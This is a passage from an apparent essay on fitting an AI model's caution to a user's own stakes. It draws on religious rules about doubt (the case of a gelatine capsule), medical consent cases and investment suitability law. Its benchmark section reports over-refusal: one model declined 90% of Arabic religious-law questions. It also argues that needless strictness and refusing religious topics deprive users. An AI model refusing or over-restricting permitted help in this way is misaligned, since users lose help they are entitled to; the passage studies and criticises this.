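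## How religious traditions handle doubt, and what that asks of an assistant

A single penalty for error, such as an L of 99, is a crude summary of what a religious user cares about. Catholic, Jewish and Muslim scholars have argued for centuries over what people should do when they aren't sure whether their religion forbids something, and no single number reproduces the rules they arrived at. A developer that adopted a user's stakes but ignored those rules could build an assistant that is stricter than the user's religion, or cautious about the wrong things.

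The rules often depend on the kind of doubt. The user with the capsule may be unsure about a fact (which animal the gelatine came from) or about the law (whether Islam forbids pig gelatine at all). The assistant's 93% estimate applies only to the factual question.

### The Catholic dispute over the safer course

Under tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", a person who doubts whether an act is allowed must not do it. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina argued instead that people may follow a probable opinion even when the contrary opinion is more probable. "Probable" meant that good arguments or respected experts supported the opinion, not that it was more than 50% likely to be true. Medina's view became known as probabilism, and many Jesuits adopted it. Probabiliorists took a position between the two.

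| Position | When may a person do something that might be forbidden? | Papal ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tutiorism | Only if it is certainly allowed | Alexander VIII condemned it in 1690 |
| Probabiliorism | If the case for allowing it is the stronger one | No condemnation |
| Probabilism | If the case for allowing it is solid, even if the case against is stronger | No condemnation |
| Laxism | If there is any case for allowing it, however slight | Innocent XI condemned it in 1679 |

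Suppose a Catholic thinks it 60% likely that a gelatine dessert breaks the rule against eating meat on a Friday in Lent. A tutiorist or a probabiliorist would leave the dessert, but a probabilist could eat it if there were solid arguments that it was allowed. Calculating expected choiceworthiness would also require an estimate of how grave the sin would be. Probabilists didn't need one because they held that a doubtful law doesn't bind, so someone who breaks it in good faith has not sinned, and there is no large loss to multiply by the 60%.

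Probabilists made exceptions where a mistake would do harm no matter what the person believed. A hunter who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a man must not shoot, no matter how good the reasons to think it's a deer. A doctor has to choose the safer remedy. Doubt about whether something contains pork resembles the hunter's doubt if swallowing pork unknowingly is itself a harm, but not if it only breaks a rule.

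Pascal attacked probabilism in his satirical *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). His fictional Jesuit explains that one respected author can make an opinion probable, so a penitent can nearly always find an opinion that suits. The Jesuit adds that a confessor must absolve a penitent who follows a probable opinion, even if the confessor believes the opposite. Pascal thought this scandalous, but a user might want much the same deference from an assistant. The rule stops the adviser from imposing a personal view when the other person's view has real support.

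The complaint about easy support applies well to chatbots, which can produce an opinion in favour of almost anything within seconds, sometimes by inventing one. Amar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* that Rabbi Aharon Harel, the head of an Israeli religious academy, has received references to nonexistent rabbinic rulings, with plausible book titles.

### Doubt in Jewish law

Jewish law separates commandments in the Torah from rules that rabbis added later. The Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, resolves doubts about biblical law strictly and doubts about rabbinic law leniently. One could imitate this by giving biblical prohibitions a high L and rabbinic ones a low L.

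Probability and stakes alone can't explain another of the Talmud's cases. A town has ten butchers, nine of whom sell kosher meat. If someone finds a piece of meat in the street, the Talmud permits it, because most of the town's meat is kosher. If someone buys meat from one of the ten and forgets which, the Talmud forbids it, because a doubt that arises at a fixed place counts as evenly balanced. The chance that the meat is kosher looks like 90% both times. If L is how many times worse it is to eat non-kosher meat than to refuse kosher meat, then at 90% eating makes sense only if L is at most 9, and refusing only if L is at least 9. No value of L except 9, the break-even point, gives both rulings. An assistant that knew only the probability and the user's L would get one of them wrong.

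In Jewish law, two doubts together can permit what one doubt would not. A Jewish user might reason that a gelatine capsule is probably not from a pig, and that even if it is, the rabbis who permit such gelatine may be right. Hayyim Ozer Grodzinski, a leading Lithuanian rabbi of the early twentieth century, permitted gelatine made from dry bones, while Aharon Kotler in America forbade it. But many authorities don't count a doubt that comes only from not knowing what others know. If the manufacturer knows which animal it used, the assistant's uncertainty may not count, and the user would need to ask the manufacturer.

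If a little forbidden food falls into a permitted dish by accident, the dish generally remains permitted when there is at least sixty times as much permitted food. The trace then counts as nothing, so an assistant that warned about it because L is 99 would be mistaken about the user's stakes. But nobody may deliberately dilute forbidden food to eat it, and an ingredient that gives a food its form, as rennet does for cheese, isn't negligible just because there is little of it. The sixty-to-one rule is therefore little help with a capsule whose shell is mostly gelatine.

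### Precaution, necessity and gelatine in Islamic law

In a well-known saying, the Prophet Muhammad placed doubtful matters between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful, and praised people who avoid what is doubtful. Jurists call this avoidance *ihtiyat*, or precaution. They balance it with the maxims that doubt doesn't overturn certainty and that things are lawful until there is evidence against them. In another report, some people told the Prophet that they had been given meat and didn't know whether anyone had spoken God's name over it. He told them to say the name themselves and eat.

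Many jurists reverse the presumption for meat and treat it as unlawful until they know the animal was slaughtered properly. This matters for the capsule because some Muslims also reject gelatine from cattle that were not slaughtered by Islamic rules. Even if the capsule is pork-free, saying so may not tell them whether its gelatine is lawful.

Necessity can remove the prohibition. The Qur'an excuses a person who is driven to eat forbidden food without wanting to disobey, and jurists commonly extend this to medicine when the patient really needs it and has no lawful alternative. In the formula for the confidence threshold, a greater need for the medicine counts as greater harm from getting no answer. But for these jurists the substance is no longer forbidden to that patient, so L itself falls. An assistant that kept L at 99 for the only available treatment for a dangerous infection would be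 applying the prohibition in the user's religion without its exception for necessity.

The dispute over gelatine is about whether a forbidden substance becomes lawful when it turns into a different one. Jurists agree that this happens when wine turns into vinegar by itself. Among the four main Sunni schools of law, Hanafi and Maliki jurists have generally applied the principle widely, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists have mostly confined it to a few cases. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, ruled that Muslims may not use pig gelatine in food. The 1995 conference in Kuwait accepted the principle for gelatine.

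Manufacturers make gelatine by breaking down collagen, the main protein in skin and bone, and jurists disagree partly over whether the result is a new substance. Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya (2026), in *Halal-NeSyNet*, note that laboratories have methods for detecting pig derivatives, including gelatine. This gives some support to those who say the change is incomplete, but being able to detect the source doesn't settle whether the law should treat gelatine as the same substance. A Hanafi can accept the principle of transformation and still deny that gelatine qualifies, so even the user's school doesn't determine the answer.

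### Whether an honest mistake is a sin

The three traditions also differ over how bad it is to break a rule by accident. Catholic teaching excuses people for ignorance they could not have overcome. Muslims commonly hold that God pardons honest mistakes. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) cites a saying that even a jurist who errs after sincere effort earns a reward. Biblical law required an offering for some accidental sins, so in Judaism an honest mistake can still need atonement.

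How bad an error is can therefore depend on what the assistant tells the user. If it says flatly that the capsule is pork-free and is wrong, a Muslim user who swallows it may not have sinned. If it mentions the 7% chance and the user swallows the capsule anyway, the user has knowingly accepted the risk. The assistant should still mention the doubt, because a user who asks about gelatine wants to act on the answer. The Talmud has a principle that it is better for people to sin by accident than deliberately, but it is meant for people who would ignore a warning. The excuse for honest mistakes also normally assumes a reasonable inquiry, and an assistant that conceals its uncertainty prevents the user from making one.

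### Two observant users with the same prescription

Suppose Maryam and Yusuf are devout Sunni Muslims who believe that swallowing pig gelatine would be a serious sin. An assistant tells them both it is 93% sure that a capsule contains fish gelatine. Maryam follows the maxim that things are lawful until there is evidence against them. She has asked a reliable source and found no sign of pork, so she is satisfied. Yusuf practises precaution and wants written confirmation from the manufacturer. They agree on how bad and how likely the outcome is, and differ only in the rule they follow when in doubt. Maryam's sister accepts the Kuwait ruling and doesn't much mind which animal the gelatine came from.

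An assistant that knows only that all three are Muslims can often avoid guessing by giving a conditional answer. It could say that the capsule is probably fish gelatine, that some scholars accept pig gelatine because they consider it transformed while others don't, and that anyone who avoids doubtful ingredients should check with the manufacturer.

People who judge models' answers disagree in a similar way. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models' answers suit Arab culture, raters scored a reply to someone under the legal age who wanted beer. One gave it 5 for refusing to help a minor, while two gave it 1 because it ignored the religious ban on alcohol and advised waiting until the legal age. Across the study, lenient raters averaged 4.0 to 4.3 and strict raters averaged 1.0 to 2.1. A developer that trained its assistant on the average rating would get a level of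 strictness that few of the raters held.

### How models do on religious questions

An assistant can apply a user's rules only if it can identify them correctly. Atif and colleagues tested six models on 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce, in English and Arabic, asking for the ruling of each of the four Sunni schools. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best; its answers were fully correct 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. In English it got 56% right for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki.

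The researchers also told the three best models that any wrong answer could have extreme consequences and that they should say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. In English it declined 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and was wrong about 45% of the time. Stronger warnings reduced how often Fanar, an Arabic-English model from Qatar, declined in English, from 25% of the time to 4%.

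The stated stakes were the same in both languages, so they can't explain why Gemini's caution differed so much. Even in Arabic, about nine in ten of its attempted answers were right, which would satisfy a user with an L of 4 but not one with an L of 99. Each language had only 48 questions, so the 1% represents at most one question.

Newer models know far more. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions about Islamic law. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1% right and GPT-5 got 83.5%, although choosing the right ruling from a list is easier than producing it. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) found that most general multilingual models scored below 30% on free-form questions, but it mainly tested small models. Letting one of these models search the Qur'an repeatedly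 before answering raised its score from 22% to 49%. The test leaves out disputed questions, where looking up a text helps least.

Abdelaal and colleagues also wrote 800 questions in which each of the four options is the correct ruling of a different school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which is puzzling because 35.6% of 800 answers would be far from chance. Even a model with no preference would give the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time to a Maliki user who doesn't mention a school, so it needs to ask or to name the school it is following. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that chatbots commonly attributed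 opinions to unnamed "scholars", which leaves the user unable to tell whose ruling they are getting.

Models can also accept a user's mistake about the religion. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 items from seven Sunni and Shia schools. The best model was correct 68% of the time, and six accepted false premises in more than 40% of the questions that contained them. If a user writes "since every school forbids all gelatine", an assistant that accepts this may talk them out of a medicine their own scholars allow.

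There is less evidence for other religions. On HalachaBench, a set of 60 questions from the exams of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly 80 out of 100 without the internet or reference books, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Искусственный интеллект сдал экзамен на раввина* (2026). AI systems did the grading, and the winning model had helped to write the criteria, so the score may be too generous. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), which covers 14 models and 120 Christian scenarios, found that telling a model to compare perspectives helped on questions where faithful traditions differ, but could be counterproductive on core doctrine and in urgent pastoral situations. The conditional answer about gelatine suits the first kind of question, but someone who has just stopped taking a heart drug because of its capsule needs medical help before a comparison of religious opinions.

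Judging ingredients depends heavily on reading the label correctly. *HalalBench* (2026) points out that gelatine can appear as the code E441, and that a scanner may misread a label without any sign of failure. Fauzan and colleagues trained a small classifier that treats gelatine as doubtful unless the label states an acceptable source for that ingredient. Simpler text classifiers passed 13% to 22% of the products that should have failed, partly because they applied "plant-based" beside one ingredient to another. In a simulated warehouse, the new system cleared 49% of goods automatically, and 0.76% of those should not have passed. That error rate is just low enough for a user with an L of 99. However, the researchers used their own rules to set the correct answers, and most of the labels were artificial, so the figures show how well the system follows one policy.

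### What religious authorities advise, and the danger of too much strictness

Egypt's official fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, ruled in September 2025 that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for a fatwa, a scholar's answer to a question about religious law. One reason it gives in *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* is that rulings vary with time, place and the questioner's circumstances, and no program yet handles this variation as flexibly as a person. It considers using AI permissible in itself.

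Rabbi Harel takes a similar view. In Amar's account, Harel uses AI almost daily because it "gets half the things right", and finds it helpful for locating sources that people then check in the books. But he would not let it decide between conflicting authorities. He says he is afraid of giving a questioner a wrong answer, and regards that fear as part of the job. The test results give clerics reasonable grounds for caution, though they also have an interest in people continuing to consult them.

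A user who accepts this advice can still ask the assistant about the capsule. Finding out which animal the gelatine came from takes information from the manufacturer, not a fatwa. The assistant can also report what different jurists have ruled and leave the choice to the user and whichever scholar the user trusts. Refusing to discuss gelatine because the subject is religious would withhold help that neither Dar al-Ifta nor Harel objects to.

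Religious traditions don't generally treat the strictest answer as the safe one, though developers may assume it is safe for a religious user. The Qur'an tells believers not to forbid the good things God has made lawful, and the Jerusalem Talmud compares forbidding what is permitted to permitting what is forbidden. Rabbis have often allowed sick people to swallow non-kosher capsules, since taking a pill isn't the normal way of eating. An assistant that advised avoiding anything doubtful would deprive patients of these permissions.

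Strictness can also enter through a choice that nobody presents as religious. Fauzan and colleagues' rules accept wine once it has turned into vinegar, but classify gelatine from pigs as non-halal despite its transformation. The researchers acknowledge that this is one conservative policy and that no certification body has reviewed it. The policy is sensible for a warehouse, where wrongly rejecting a shipment only delays it. But a medical assistant using the same rules would tell Maryam's sister that her capsule is forbidden, when the scholars she follows say it isn't.

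## Court rulings and professional rules in medicine and finance

Doctors and financial advisers usually know more about a risk than the people they advise, and they can disagree with them about how much it matters. Courts and regulators, unlike religious scholars, had to write rules for people of any religion or none. Since the 1950s, both professions have had to give more weight to the client's estimate of the stakes, although the professional still makes some decisions.

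### What a doctor has to mention

In 1957 an English court ruled against a patient named Bolam, who was injured during electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment that causes muscle spasms and occasionally breaks a bone. *The Montgomery Case*, from the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow, reports that Bolam's doctor gave no muscle relaxant and used no restraints. The doctor mentioned the risk of a fracture only to patients who asked, and told them it was very slight. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* reports that a psychiatrist told the court full details "may drive a patient away". The judge held that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors disagree. To win his claim about the missing warning, Bolam would have had to prove that every reasonable doctor would have warned him and that he would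 then have refused the treatment.

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit broke with this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe back pain, had a spinal operation. His surgeon, Dr Spence, didn't tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that the risk was "a very slight possibility" and that mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court ordered a new trial. It held that medical custom can't determine what doctors must tell patients, because whether a risk is worth taking is often not a medical judgement. Doctors must instead disclose a risk if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in what they know, or should know, to be the patient's situation.

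In 1985 the House of Lords decided a very similar case the opposite way. Mrs Sidaway became paraplegic after spinal surgery, and her surgeon had not mentioned that risk, which was below 1%. She lost because other neurosurgeons would not have mentioned it either.

The American judges said the best rule for patients would require doctors to disclose whatever the particular patient, rather than a reasonable one, would think significant, but they thought it unfair to make doctors guess. They also worried about hindsight. A patient who sues must show that a warning would have changed the decision, and someone who has been paralysed is likely to say that it would. The court therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. Neither worry carries much weight when a user has told an assistant that pork is forbidden to them, because the developer doesn't have to guess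 and the message is a record from before anything went wrong.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court made a doctor's duty to disclose risks depend partly on what matters to the individual patient. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this, although Mrs Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Dr McLellan thought the chance of a grave outcome for the baby was very small. She also believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not consider to be in their interests. According to the evidence, the risk was about 0.2% for a nerve injury to the arm and under 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death.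 The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and pressure on the umbilical cord deprived him of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, and would have been born uninjured by planned caesarean.

The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and found for the health board, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, about an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the patient's only good eye.

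The courts in Montgomery's case differed mainly over which outcome to count. The Scottish judges considered the tiny chance of a grave injury to the baby, while the Supreme Court considered the 9–10% chance of an emergency that is frightening and dangerous for the mother as well. The Supreme Court said that a risk's materiality can't be reduced to percentages, because it also depends on how the outcome would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. It quoted an earlier judgment about a 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would harm the baby. A doctor may consider that chance insubstantial and the harm not necessarily grave, while the patient sees a potential catastrophe. In a separate opinion, Lady Hale suspected that Dr McLellan's objection to caesareans was really a moral preference for natural birth. A developer who treats pork gelatine as only a nuisance is also making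 a value judgement, though it may look like a technical setting.

Doctors still control part of the decision. They may withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but not merely to prevent a choice they consider unwise. They also don't have to give treatment they consider futile, even if the patient demands it. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional opinion, under the Bolam test, still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and so which ones a doctor has to mention. The patient's values help determine which risks of those treatments matter. Roughly half of American states still judge disclosure by medical custom.

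Suppose a doctor prescribes the capsule with a 7% chance of containing pork gelatine. If the doctor only had to consider what a reasonable patient would want to know, the doctor could probably say nothing, because most patients wouldn't mind. If the doctor knows that this patient avoids pork, the reasoning in *Montgomery* favours mentioning the gelatine. However, the ruling concerns risks of injury, and a court might decide that swallowing a forbidden ingredient isn't an injury.

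### Refusing blood

Courts have also decided what a doctor may do when a patient has already made a choice the doctor thinks is disastrous. In June 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at a hospital in Ontario after a car crash that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse. It said in French that she was a Jehovah's Witness, wanted no blood under any circumstances, understood what that implied and would accept alternatives such as saline. Dr Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition worsened, and he refused to stop when her daughter arrived and objected. Mrs Malette recovered well and sued him.

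In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery, which is touching someone without consent. Dr Shulman had given a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a signed card refusing one. The judges accepted that he had treated her competently and might have saved her life. He argued that she might have left the religion, signed under family pressure or without understanding the danger, or changed her mind on learning that she could die. The court found no evidence for any of this, and said it was not for the doctor to "second-guess the reasonableness of the decision". It added that a doctor who honours such a card has not failed in any duty, even if the patient dies.

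Without the card, Dr Shulman could lawfully have given her the blood. In an emergency, doctors may presume that an unconscious patient wants what a reasonable person would want, unless they know otherwise. An assistant could similarly assume a typical user's stakes until a user states their own. A doctor could reasonably ask a conscious patient whether an old card still reflects their wishes. If the patient is unconscious, any change in the religion's rules since they signed the card would be weak evidence that they have changed their mind.

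A clear refusal helps only if it reaches the person who acts on it. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a Jehovah's Witness had registered an advance directive and a lasting power of attorney in 2017, both refusing blood, but she received transfusions during emergency surgery the following year. According to the court's *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), Spain violated her right to private life because the process that authorised the treatment left out essential information about her recorded wishes. Assistants could easily fail in the same way. A user might explain the rule about pork in one conversation, then ask a shopping agent without access to that conversation to order the medicine.

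The Supreme Court of Canada reached a different result for a minor in *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009). A.C., a devout Jehovah's Witness aged 14 years and 10 months, was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease. She had signed a directive refusing blood a few months earlier. A judge ordered transfusions, and the Supreme Court upheld the order and the law behind it, with one judge dissenting. Manitoba presumes that patients aged 16 or over should decide for themselves, unless they don't understand the decision or its consequences. For younger patients, a court decides what is in their best interests. The majority said that a younger patient's views should count for more the more mature she is, and that courts should examine her maturity more closely the more serious the possible harm. If a court is satisfied that she is mature enough, it should respect her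 choice.

C and Mrs Malette held the same belief, and both had put it in writing. The courts treated them differently because they were less willing to assume that a 14-year-old's decision was fully her own, not because they thought the belief was mistaken. A developer can use that distinction only crudely, because the user's age is often unknown to the assistant.

### Thresholds in diagnostic software

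Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski apply similar reasoning to AI in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022). Their main example is a breast cancer screening program that estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram. Someone has to set the threshold probability at which the program recommends calling the patient back, typically for a biopsy. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but produces more false alarms. A programmer who sets one threshold for everyone therefore decides, on every patient's behalf, how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

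The threshold takes the same form as the one for deferring to a user of doubtful competence. If F is how bad a needless recall is, M how bad a missed cancer is and p the probability of cancer, recalling the patient is at least as good when

p ≥ F/(F + M).

Birch and colleagues use 70% as an example of a built-in threshold, which would suit only a patient who thinks a needless recall is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed cancer. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about their argument, suggests 90% or higher for someone who is averse to treatment, which makes a needless recall at least nine times as bad. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall would want a threshold of 5%. Both published figures are only illustrations, but few patients would choose them for a first biopsy, which shows how easily a plausible percentage can hide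 odd values.

The commentary compares six ways of organising the decision:

| Pathway | What the AI provides | Clinician's part | Uses the patient's values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation to suit the patient | Yes |
| B | A recommendation to suit the patient | Accepts or overturns it | Yes |
| C | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation | No |
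| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Accepts or overturns it | No |
| E | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | None | No |
| F | A recommendation to suit the patient | None | Yes |

Birch and colleagues recommend developing pathways A and B. Pathway C shows that keeping a human involved isn't enough, because a clinician who knows nothing about the patient's values has to use someone else's. They object to pathway F because patients would not trust it. They cite a Dutch survey in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist, and their own survey of American patient-advocacy groups, most of which accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most respondents also disliked the idea of a doctor or program hiding uncertainty from them or handling it without considering their values. The surveys are several years old and attitudes to AI may have changed,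 but the objection to fixed thresholds doesn't depend on them.

In their commentary, Birch and colleagues propose finding out patients' values with a questionnaire modelled on the ones investors fill in. Patients would say how strongly they agree with statements such as that they would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. They could also say how much they value extra years of life at different levels of health. Birch and colleagues want patients to be able to override their usual answers on particular occasions. They admit that the wording of questions can sway people, and that many patients have never heard of over-diagnosis. The program's probability may also look more precise than it is, so giving a range is sometimes more honest. Such questionnaires may also not measure anything stable.

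Some patients won't answer and others have no preference, so the software still needs what the commentary calls a "sensible default". The commentary doesn't explain how to choose one. The reasonable-patient standard in *Canterbury* suggests basing it on what patients in that position generally think, not on what the software company thinks. A screening service may also need to limit patients' choices, because biopsy appointments are limited and a very low threshold for one patient could delay another's biopsy.

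### Advising investors

Finance has such questionnaires because regulators require firms to know their clients. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since June 2020. Brokers must have a reasonable basis for believing that an investment they recommend to a retail customer is in that customer's best interest, and they may not put their own interests first. They must consider the customer's age, finances, objectives, time horizon and risk tolerance, and anything else the customer tells them. An older suitability rule from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, still covers recommendations outside the regulation. Investment advisers are governed by a separate 1940 law and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's interest throughout the relationship.

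The EU directive MiFID II requires a firm to assess suitability before it gives investment advice or manages a portfolio. The firm has to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. If it doesn't get the information it needs, it must not make a recommendation.

Risk tolerance is how much loss a client is willing to accept. Capacity for loss is how much the client could lose without giving up something they need. An investment has to fit both, so the lower of the two sets the limit.

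Suppose Daniel is 64 and about to retire with €200,000 in savings. He needs €150,000 of that to top up a small state pension. He enjoys taking risks, wants to put everything into shares, and says truthfully that he wouldn't worry if they fell by half. Such a fall would leave him with €100,000, which is €50,000 less than he needs. If he put half his savings into shares and the rest into something that held its value, the same fall would cost him €50,000, the most he can afford to lose. An adviser who plans for a fall of that size can therefore recommend putting at most half his savings into shares.

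Daniel can still buy more shares without advice. The American rule covers recommendations, and EU law lets clients place their own orders, with a warning in some cases. The adviser is therefore limiting only what the firm will recommend. If Daniel had asked the firm to manage his money, the suitability rules would also limit what it could buy for him.

Capacity for loss measures the client's stakes, not the professional's. The €150,000 is what Daniel needs for his own life, and it depends partly on how he wants to live. If he would happily move in with his brother, he can afford to lose more. An adviser who still insisted on €150,000 would be imposing their own idea of a decent retirement. A good adviser makes sure that Daniel has considered how a loss would affect him, and then uses his answer. For the user with the capsule, the corresponding question is whether they can safely go without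 the medicine.

Since August 2022, EU firms have also had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences. Clients can ask for a minimum share of investments that meet the EU's definition of "environmentally sustainable" or of "sustainable", or for products that consider harm to the environment or society. Advisers should raise the subject after the financial questions, so that a client's values guide the choice among products that already suit their finances. Advisers may treat clients who express no preference as neutral. If no product meets a client's preferences, the client may relax them, but the firm has to record the decision and its reasons. The European Commission proposed changes to the rules on advice in 2023 and to the sustainability definitions in 2025, so these details may change.

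The required questions don't cover every moral objection. Suppose Amina believes that Islam forbids her to receive interest. Her belief isn't a sustainability preference under the EU's definition, which a green bond could meet while paying interest. Once she tells her adviser, though, the belief becomes part of her objectives under the EU rules. In the United States, a broker would also have to consider it.

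Amina has €40,000 and will need €30,000 of it in two years for a deposit on a home. The usual advice would be to keep the €30,000 in a savings account, where it would earn about €1,830 at 3% a year. Amina believes on religious grounds that earning interest is wrong, so she loses nothing she wanted by refusing it, though her adviser might see the €1,830 as the price of her objection. An adviser could also respect her religion and still serve her badly by putting all €40,000 into a fund of religiously screened shares. If the fund fell by 40%, she would have €24,000 and could not pay the deposit.

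The adviser should therefore look for a stable place for the €30,000 that pays no interest, such as a plain current account or a profit-sharing account that Amina's own scholar accepts. Only the other €10,000 is available for shares. The adviser should also tell her that 2% inflation would reduce the purchasing power of the €30,000 by nearly €1,200 over two years. The adviser can't rely on a fund's religious label, because many screened funds accept companies with some interest-bearing debt, often up to about a third of their value, and Amina may want a stricter limit.

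Regulators have also applied these duties to software. In 2017 the SEC's staff reminded automated advisers that they owe the same fiduciary duty as human ones. The EU's securities regulator said in 2024 that firms remain responsible for suitability when they use AI to advise retail clients. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a general-purpose assistant that discusses shares without claiming to be an adviser.

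### The case for a fiduciary duty on developers

An assistant's developer might owe its users a fiduciary duty even where no financial regulator requires one. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers take on this duty when people use an assistant over a long period. The developer controls how the assistant behaves, and users come to rely on it without being able to check how the developer trained it. Lange treats the assistant's design as decisive. By making the assistant seem concerned for users' interests, the developer invites them to rely on it, which Lange counts as an undertaking to act for them even if the terms of service deny it. Control over other people's interests isn't enough by itself, since employers have that too and are not their employees' fiduciaries.

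Lange derives four duties from this. Loyalty forbids the developer from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Care requires informed judgement, including efforts to detect harms users can't see. Candour requires telling users what they need to know to protect themselves, and good faith requires the developer to use its control for purposes users could reasonably expect. A developer can breach these duties without hurting anyone, just as a trustee commits a breach by investing the trust's money in a business the trustee profits from, even if the investment does well.

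Good faith bears most directly on whose estimate of the stakes to use. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. The change costs the developer money, and it explains its reasons in advance. Lange thinks this is still a breach, because users signed up for an assistant, not for the developer's view of what is good for them. Suppose a user has told an assistant to be strict about pork, and an update makes it more relaxed because the developer thinks such users worry too much. On Lange's account, the user has a complaint even if the developer is right. The developer may still make changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and third parties, if that is its real reason.

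The argument is much less useful for judging an assistant's original settings. Lange says good faith applies only once someone has started using the product, and developers have "wide latitude in initial design", so a developer that set L at 4 from the beginning would not have breached good faith. The duty of care might require more, since under it the developer must act in line with the user's interests, but that again raises the question of who decides what those interests are. A new user's single question about a capsule might not create the relationship, whereas Lange thinks months of use with custom instructions ordinarily would.

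Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty on such a scale, and that calling platforms fiduciaries might displace stronger regulation. In response, Lange covers a narrower set of products and proposes changes inside companies, such as independent reviews, instead of lawsuits. The conflict is still hard to remove because a developer may train an assistant on the same measures of engagement that bring in revenue, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. If users dislike warnings and refusals, that training could make the assistant less cautious than they would want on reflection.

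### Differences between assistants and professionals

A doctor can examine a patient, check their age and see them again next week, whereas an assistant may have only a few typed sentences, possibly about somebody else. A doctor can also be sued or lose their licence, but any legal duty over an assistant has to fall on a company whose staff have never met the user. In this respect, a bank that writes one questionnaire for all its clients is more like a developer than a surgeon is. The suitability rules show that a firm can serve many people under one policy and still adjust its recommendations to each of them.

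Some of the differences make a duty to individual users easier to meet. An assistant can ask one more question with almost no effort and keep a written record of the answer. Opponents of the rule in *Montgomery* argued that consultations are too short to discuss risks properly. The UK Supreme Court imposed the duty anyway, and the same objection is weaker when a developer makes it.

The court also considered the objections that doctors would practise defensively and that lawsuits would become harder to predict. It accepted some unpredictability to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. The ruling is good evidence that a legal system can operate with a standard that depends on the individual patient, but only studies of patients could show whether the standard makes them healthier or happier.

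The law protects a patient's refusal of blood especially strongly because the law of battery treats the body as the patient's own. That supports a user who doesn't want an assistant to order a pork capsule for them. It gives less support to the curious user who would accept a 70% answer, because the right to refuse something doesn't include a right to demand it, as with Bob's feeding tube.

Court cases also overrepresent failures to warn. As the D.C. Circuit explained, patients can't win damages over an undisclosed risk unless it materialises and harms them. Patients who refuse a good treatment because of a needless warning rarely sue, so a developer that learned only from judgments would warn too often. The UK Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Montgomery*, saying that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" and that the purpose of the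 conversation is for the patient to understand the choice.

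## Surveys of how people weigh errors, and ways to find out

A duty to consider what matters to the individual changes little if patients and doctors nearly always agree about the stakes. A company also can't fulfil that duty without some way of learning what its users care about. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly in medicine and in experiments with small gambles.

### Strokes and bleeds

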